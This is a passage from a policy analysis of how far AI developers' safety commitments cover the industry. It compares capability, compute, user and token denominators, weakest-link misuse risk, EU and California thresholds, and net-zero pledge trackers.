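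These weights were crude. A loan to a failing company counted the same as a loan to a very safe one, so banks had a reason to prefer the riskier loan, which paid more interest. The Basel Committee's second set of rules, from 2004, let large banks estimate the risk of their loans with their own models if supervisors approved. The weights became more detailed, but a bank could now hold less capital if it estimated lower risks.

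Several studies suggest that banks took advantage of this. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2014), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, examined 115 banks in 21 countries and found that average risk weights fell once a bank had permission to use its own models. The effect was stronger in banks short of capital and in countries with weak supervision. The fall could partly reflect better measurement, since a bank's loans might be safer than the standard weights assume.

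German loan records allow a more direct test, because they show what happened to the loans afterwards. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) found that banks systematically underreported risk when they used their own models, and did so more when they had more to gain. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than they reported.

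The Basel Committee responded in 2017 with a rule that, once fully in force, stops a bank's total risk-weighted assets under its own models from falling below 72.5% of the total under the standard weights. A similar floor could limit the effect of AI companies' claims about their own safeguards. In the invented example, the signatory's standard total is 250, so its own assessment could not reduce that below 181. Coverage would then be 60% instead of 43% (own calculation).

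AI companies currently have less reason than banks to understate risk, because no capital requirement depends on their estimates. That would change if a law attached duties or costs to a high risk weight. A bigger difference is that bank supervisors can check estimates against thousands of actual defaults. There is almost no comparable data on severe AI harms, so a company's estimates could be badly wrong for years, by mistake or on purpose, before anyone found out.

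### When one uncovered model is enough

Adding up risk-weighted use assumes that harm is proportional to it, so raising coverage from 90% to 95% would halve the uncovered harm. This assumption fails for some harms, because an attacker needs only one suitable model and can choose which one to use.

Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied goods that a whole community shares, such as protection from a flood. The usual theory assumed that everyone's contributions add up. Hirshleifer pointed out that the community sometimes gets only the smallest contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. As a formula, which Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, restated in a short correction:

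X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

X is the protection everyone gets, and each x is one person's contribution. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied the idea to computer security using the example of a city wall. If an attacker can choose where to climb, the strength of the defence depends on the wall's lowest point, and raising the rest achieves nothing.

Suppose 1,000 people want to use AI for an attack, and signatories' models account for 95% of all AI use. If the attackers chose models in the same proportions as everyone else, 50 of them would use an uncovered model. But if signatories' safeguards work and attackers can switch freely, all 1,000 could end up using an uncovered model, which would make the 95% figure almost irrelevant even though it is correct (own calculation, invented numbers).

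Varian also showed that when participants' costs of providing protection vary, weakest-link systems become less reliable as the number of participants grows. The participant with the highest cost determines the result, and a larger group is more likely to include someone with a very high cost. By analogy, each new developer of capable models makes it more likely that at least one will find safeguards too expensive.

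Hirshleifer was more hopeful in one respect, arguing that people contribute closer to the ideal amount in weakest-link situations than in ordinary ones because nobody can rely on a neighbour to make up for their own neglect. Disasters are an example, since survival may depend on everybody doing their part. This argument applies to AI only if careless developers expect to suffer from the resulting harm themselves. A company whose model helps criminals rob banks in another country may suffer very little.

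### The most capable uncovered model

For weakest-link harms, the capability of the strongest model whose developer hasn't signed is more informative than a percentage. The capability figure would come with a date, a named risk and a comparison with the best covered model. The ExploitBench results from July 2026 are an example.

| Model | Developer signed Seoul | Open-weight | ExploitBench score |
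|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Yes | No | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | No | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | No | 38% |
| Kimi K3 | No | Planned for late July | 32% |
| GLM-5.2 | Yes | Yes | 21% or 24% |

*Scores from CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 and from UK AISI and CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3, which give slightly different results for GLM-5.2.*

The most capable uncovered model in this comparison was Kimi K3, with a little over half the leader's score. Reporting the most capable uncovered model requires no weights or usage counts. Unlike a coverage percentage, this measure can't improve merely because signatories gain customers.

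DeepSeek's new policy uses a similar comparison to sort each model into one of three tiers for each of four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A model weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model is in the lowest tier, on the reasoning that it adds little danger if people can already download a stronger one. A model that matches the leading closed models is in the highest. Models in the middle and highest tiers need more analysis before DeepSeek may publish their weights. ChinaTechNews notes that the company assigns the tiers by expert judgement, with no fixed numerical limits.

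A developer that hasn't signed the commitments isn't necessarily careless. DeepSeek, for example, now has a published risk policy, which several signatories still lacked in December 2025.

The most dangerous model may come from a signatory. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Zhipu delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. Staff and members of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote in a joint report with the House committee on China that anyone could remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. Because Zhipu has signed the Seoul Commitments, a report on the most capable uncovered model would have left GLM-5.3 out. Readers concerned with the danger would also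 want to know the most capable model that people can run without safeguards, whether or not its developer has signed.

### Why the amount of use still matters

The weakest-link argument assumes that attackers know which model is best for them and can get it to work, and that the defences they face are equally strong however many others are trying. None of these assumptions is quite true, so the amount of uncovered use still affects the risk.

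Attackers don't always choose the strongest model available. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. GLM-5.3 was already free to download and was more capable at hacking. The committee wants to limit the use of Chinese AI, so its account may not be neutral, and one case proves little about attackers in general. Still, the case suggests that habit, price or a convenient tool can matter more than a benchmark score.

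UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but about 70 runs with it cost as much as one with Opus (own calculation). Reporting only the strongest uncovered model would leave out a weaker one that far more criminals can afford.

The attacker's skill also affects the risk. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts, but UK AISI and CAISI had already given it access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. Saxe argues that no single task holds back most cybercrime, and that private AI agents could change cybercrime by helping with many tasks at once. If so, the harm depends on how many criminals adopt such agents and learn to use them well, not only on whether one dangerous model exists.

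Defences can also deter attacks. In Varian's model of a defender and an attacker, the attacker gives up if the defender's costs are low enough compared with what the defender stands to lose.

Most real cases probably fall between the additive rule and the weakest-link rule. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) treats Hirshleifer's rule, the weakest link, as the extreme case of a broader "weaker-link" class, in which low contributions matter more than high ones but do not alone determine the outcome. In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 attackers already use the uncovered model. If 40% of the other 950 are willing and able to switch to it, 430 attackers will use it (own calculation, invented numbers). That is between the 50 implied by the 95% share and the 1,000 implied by the weakest-link rule.

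The right point between these extremes depends on the harm. When criminals hijack people's AI agents with hidden instructions, every additional user of a vulnerable agent is another possible victim, so risk-weighted use is a sensible measure. For an engineered pandemic, where one success could be enough, the most capable uncovered model is more informative. Even then, a model with a million downloads is more likely to reach someone able and willing to misuse it than a model with a hundred.

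## Comparing the measures and choosing among them

The companies that signed the Seoul Commitments account for 14% to 96% of AI, depending on the denominator. An empty cell in the table means the available data don't support a figure.

| Denominator | What is counted | Seoul coverage | Date | Data quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier capability | Top 10 models | 90% | 30 October 2026 | Good |
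| Frontier capability | Top 20 models | 70–75% | 30 October 2026 | Good |
| Training compute | FLOP in known final runs above 10^25 | 96% | Mid-2025 | Fair, but out of date |
| Training compute | FLOP in all final runs of 2026 | | | |
| Training compute (rough proxy) | Computing capacity owned | About 66%, at most 87% | December 2025 | Fair |
| Users | Distinct users of AI services | 63–84% | May 2025 to December 2026 | Weak, because companies count differently |
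| Inference tokens | All tokens worldwide | | | |
| Inference tokens | Tokens on OpenRouter | 14–43% | 23–29 November 2026 | Good for OpenRouter, poor for the world |
| Risk-weighted use | Use multiplied by risk weights | | | |

*Own calculations.*

Part of the difference between the measures comes from their dates. Signatories had 74–89% of tokens on OpenRouter in 2025, not far below their 96% share of known training FLOP in mid-2025. Their token share fell sharply later, when DeepSeek and Tencent took over much of the platform's cheap, high-volume work. Comparing a 2025 figure for one denominator with a late 2026 figure for another can therefore exaggerate how much the two measures differ.

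The rest of the spread is probably real. Signatories make nearly all of the very best models, but many customers who pay by the token choose a cheaper model that is good enough.

### The three regimes side by side

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* lists the first 17 signatories of the Chinese commitments, including Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent. Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax (under its legal name, Shanghai Xiyu Technology) are on both this list and the Seoul list. Moonshot and Xiaomi are on neither.

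ByteDance's only signatory is Volcano Engine, its cloud business. The table assumes that this signature covers all of ByteDance. If it doesn't, the Chinese total falls by up to 382 million users of the Doubao app.

| What is counted | Date | Seoul Commitments | Joint Commitment | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 models | 30 October 2026 | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Top 20 models | 30 October 2026 | 70–75% | 65% | About 25% |
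| FLOP in known final runs above 10^25 | Mid-2025 | 96% | 88% | 3–8% |
| Computing capacity owned | December 2025 | About 66% | About 39% | At most about 5% |
| Distinct users | May 2025 to December 2026 | 63–84% | 63–84% | 16–37% |
| All tokens worldwide | | | | |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | 23–29 November 2026 | 14–43% | 6–34% | 64–91% |
| Risk-weighted use | | | | |

*Own calculations. The data quality is the same as in the first table.*

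Two of the Chinese figures are rougher than the rest. The training figure is a range because it is based only on a count of models. Zhipu, ByteDance and Huawei had four of the 33 known models above 10^25 FLOP, and the other companies' totals limit how much compute those four can have used. The user figure counts all of China's 700 million generative AI users as covered, which slightly overstates coverage because some use only Moonshot's Kimi. It also leaves out people abroad who use DeepSeek or Qwen.

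The ranking of the regimes changes with the denominator. The Joint Commitment never ranks above the Seoul Commitments, but it ties with them on users and on the top ten models. The Chinese commitments come last on every measure except OpenRouter tokens, where they come first by a wide margin. Because the Joint Commitment covers nine of the top ten models and the Chinese commitments cover most of the tokens on OpenRouter, a large American platform, officials in Washington and Beijing could each truthfully claim high coverage for their own side's commitments.

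In January 2025, Singer judged that most makers of powerful generative models had signed the Seoul or the Chinese document. This was still true in late 2026. Companies that had signed at least one of the two made 18 of the top 20 models in October, and their models accounted for 95–98% of the top ten models' tokens on OpenRouter in late November (own calculations). The other two models in the top 20 came from Moonshot and Xiaomi. These figures count signatories of either document, although the two documents contain different promises.

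### Shortening and lengthening the list of signatories

The Seoul figures count every signatory, whatever it has done since. The next table first shows the figures without the eight companies for which METR listed no safety framework in December 2025. It then shows them for the full list of 20 with DeepSeek, Alibaba or ByteDance added, one at a time.

| What is counted | All 20 signatories | Only the 12 with a framework | 20 plus DeepSeek | 20 plus Alibaba | 20 plus ByteDance |
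|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 models | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Top 20 models | 75% | 65% | 80% | 80% | 75% |
| Known models above 10^25 FLOP | 91% | 73% | 91% | 91% | 94% |
| Distinct users | 63–84% | 63–84% | 70–87% | 72–87% | 83–93% |
| Tokens of OpenRouter's top ten models | 19–22% | 8–10% | 81–83% | 19–22% | 19–22% |

*Own calculations, with the same dates as above. The users row assumes that nobody uses both a current signatory's service and the new signatory's.*

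Counting only companies with a framework doesn't change coverage of the top ten models or of users, but it cuts coverage of OpenRouter's tokens by more than half. Zhipu and MiniMax account for most of that drop. Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu account for the fall in coverage of models above 10^25 FLOP. The 12 companies with frameworks have the same coverage as the six signatories of the Joint Commitment on every measure except computing capacity owned, where Amazon and Microsoft keep the larger group at about 66%.

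The list of frameworks is a year old and limited to Seoul signatories, so it leaves out DeepSeek's new risk policy. If a published policy counted without a signature, coverage of the top ten models' tokens would be 69–72% instead of 8–10% (own calculation). Whether "most" of these tokens are covered can therefore depend on whether the measure requires a signature or only a published policy.

Of the three possible recruits, DeepSeek would raise token coverage most, by about 62 percentage points. ByteDance would add the most users and is the only one of the three with a known model above 10^25 FLOP. Alibaba and DeepSeek would each raise coverage of the top 20 models by the same amount. None of the three would change coverage of the top ten, because the only uncovered model there is Moonshot's.

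Computing capacity is missing from the table because the data don't divide China's chips by company. Chinese companies together owned only about 5% of the world's capacity, so no single company among them could add more than that.

### Which measure fits which question

Building the next dangerous model requires both skill and chips, so the most useful way to identify who could do it is to combine a current capability ranking with the computing capacity each developer uses. The ranking is good, but the capacity data so far include only five developers, none of them Chinese. The record of past training runs is a poor substitute because it still lists two Inflection models above 10^25 FLOP and none from Moonshot.

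The number of users is the best measure of who is exposed to AI today. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes harms that depend on how many people use a model and hardly at all on how advanced it is. Examples include a chatbot that argues against AI regulation whenever the subject comes up and one that repeats gender stereotypes in the stories it writes. One such conversation does little, but millions could shift what a society believes. The researchers don't expect wide use alone to cause a catastrophe, but they think these milder harms are almost certainly happening already.

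Röttger and colleagues count only people who give a model input and get a response. If they also counted everyone who reads AI-written articles or sees AI-made pictures, the number would include nearly every internet user and be useless. They propose that providers with many users report, for each model, how many people sent it more than a set number of requests each month. A shared rule would remove the mismatch between ChatGPT's weekly users and Gemini's monthly ones.

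They reject surveys because people rarely know which version of a model they are using. That objection is much weaker when measuring coverage, since respondents only need to name the service, which is usually enough to identify the developer.

Nobody has credible risk weights yet, so the best available way to show where misuse could occur is to name the strongest model from a company that hasn't signed and the strongest model that people can run without safeguards. In autumn 2026, these were different models. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the general ranking among models from companies that hadn't signed, while CAISI considered GLM-5.3, from a signatory, the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

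For governments deciding which company to recruit next, the current level of coverage matters less than how much a new signature would add. For severe risks, Moonshot seems the best choice because it has the highest-ranked uncovered model and has signed neither the Seoul nor the Chinese document. DeepSeek would be next, because its token volume is enormous and its new policy may already contain much of what a signature would require. Someone more concerned about bad advice or dependence would start with ByteDance.

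### How the EU and California combined several measures

Lawmakers faced a similar problem when they decided which models or companies their rules should apply to. The European Union and California both combined measures, but in opposite ways.

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (as of 27 July 2026), a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which is almost exactly how the Seoul signatories defined frontier AI. The recital treats compute as one approximation of capability, to be supplemented with benchmarks.

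The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It must then consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or a substitute such as cost or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or biological sequences
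- benchmark results, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use
- its effect on the EU market through its reach, which the law presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end-users

The benchmark criterion can include efficient models from companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which had no known model above the compute threshold in mid-2025. The user criteria include a mediocre model that much of the population relies on, which the compute and benchmark criteria would miss.

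The threshold for business users is low for a large provider. Anthropic has 11,900 customers that spend more than $100,000, though not all of them are in the EU. The law sets no threshold for end-users.

A model that is covered because many people use it might face duties written for other dangers. Röttger and colleagues examined the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models and found that its four main risks all came from frontier capabilities. They thought most of the duties were general enough to apply to bias too, since a company could include bias tests in the same report. The Seoul Commitments have a similar weakness when their coverage is measured by users.

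The 10^25 compute threshold is also becoming outdated. In February, LexisNexis (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* that the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold but not work on the systemic-risk criteria. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission hadn't committed to an update, and expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. It was still 10^25 in July, even though Article 51 requires the Commission to change it when technical progress makes that necessary.

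California's law sets a higher compute threshold and adds a test of company size. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. Every developer of such a model must publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents. Only a "large frontier developer", with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also publish a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments. Affiliated companies' revenue counts toward the total, so a large group can't avoid the rule by putting its AI work into a small subsidiary.

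A model has to meet only one of the EU's criteria, so each criterion can bring in more models. California requires both high compute and high revenue, so its revenue test excludes companies that meet only the compute threshold. The table applies both laws to five invented cases.

| Model | EU compute presumption | EU with Annex XIII | California's framework duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, developer with $5 billion in revenue | Applies | Applies | Applies |
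| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, start-up with $50 million in revenue | Applies | Applies | Doesn't apply, but basic reporting does |
| 8 × 10^24 FLOP, scores close to the best models | Doesn't apply | Commission could designate it | Doesn't apply |
| 8 × 10^24 FLOP, average scores, 50 million users in the EU | Doesn't apply | Commission could designate it | Doesn't apply |
| DNA model that isn't general-purpose | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

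Using compute alone would impose the same paperwork on a start-up as on a large company, while using revenue alone would include every big bank that trains a small model. Combining them picks out companies that train very large models and can afford the compliance work, but it leaves out start-ups whose models could be just as dangerous. California's legislature acknowledges in the text of its law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may need further legislation.

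From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change these definitions. It has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result. These are sensible criteria for a coverage denominator too. Training compute gives developers the most advance notice, but outsiders now struggle to verify it. Anyone can check a capability ranking, though only after a model's release. User and token counts do worst, because they depend on what companies choose to disclose.

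### One headline figure or several

People will quote a single number whatever researchers recommend, as with Longterm Wiki's unsourced 80%. A well-defined official figure would at least be better. If its unit and method stayed fixed, companies and governments couldn't switch to whichever denominator looked best that year, and readers could see whether coverage was rising or falling.

A capability measure with a fixed cut-off is also a natural candidate for the Seoul Commitments. One such measure is the signatories' share of models at or above GPT-5's level, which was 80% in September 2026.

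Readers would probably take "80% of models at GPT-5's level" to mean 80% of AI. With that same figure, signatories could have a large majority of users but a small minority of tokens on OpenRouter. The figure also wouldn't show which company is missing, which a government would need to know to improve coverage. Averaging coverage across all five denominators wouldn't help, since someone would have to choose how much each one counts.

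A single figure seems defensible only for tracking whether the Seoul Commitments still apply to the makers of the models they were written for. That figure should always appear in the same sentence as its unit. Broader claims about how much of AI the commitments cover need several figures.

### How researchers track net-zero pledges

Climate researchers already report coverage against several denominators together. *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (Straub, Smit and colleagues, 2025) found that 137 of 198 national governments had a net-zero target in September 2025, and it gives those countries' share of three different totals. A net-zero target is a pledge to cut greenhouse gas emissions until forests or technology remove at least as much from the air as is still emitted.

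| Denominator | Share covered, September 2025 | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas emissions | At least 74% | −13 percentage points |
| GDP, adjusted for price levels | At least 77% | −16 percentage points |
| Population | At least 79% | −9 percentage points |

The decline happened mainly because the US government abandoned its target. This affected the three figures differently because the United States has a larger share of the world's economy than of its population. It has only about 4% of the world's people, so its withdrawal can't explain the whole nine-point drop in the population figure. Some of the rest may come from a change in method, since the researchers had begun to rely less on an old alliance's membership list as evidence that a country was considering a target.

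Net-zero figures also depend on whose targets are counted. The researchers count only national targets, but 19 American states still have their own, and including them would raise GDP coverage from 77% to 83%. In July 2026 the website of Net Zero Tracker, the project behind the report, listed 139 countries and put GDP coverage with the US states at 84% or more. *CAT net zero target evaluations* (2025), from a separate project called the Climate Action Tracker, put emissions coverage at close to 77% in October 2025, three points above Straub and colleagues' minimum. It counted around 145 countries, including some that were only considering a target.

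The trackers also publish a stricter result beside the generous one. The University of Oxford's *80% of world economy now aiming for net zero* (2021) reported that national targets covered more than 80% of GDP and 77% of emissions, but that strong commitments with clear plans covered only 10% and 5%. The 2025 report applies a similar test to the 1,245 large companies with a target, of which 7% met the minimum standard for things such as interim goals and published plans. An equivalent for AI would report coverage by all 20 Seoul signatories next to coverage by those with a safety framework.

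The comparison with climate has limits. Emissions directly cause the harm, and researchers can estimate them for every country, whereas AI has no agreed unit of risk. The three climate figures are also only five points apart, so a reader who saw one of them would not be badly misled. Straub and colleagues can use GDP and population data from 2021 because those shares change slowly, but OpenRouter's weekly token total grew about fortyfold in one year, so AI figures would need new denominators at least every few months.

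A first version for AI could have three lines: the top 20 models, distinct users and tokens. The tokens line would stay blank until the large developers report comparable totals. Each line could also name the most important company that hasn't signed. For late 2026, that would be Moonshot for capability, ByteDance for users and, judging by OpenRouter data, DeepSeek for tokens.
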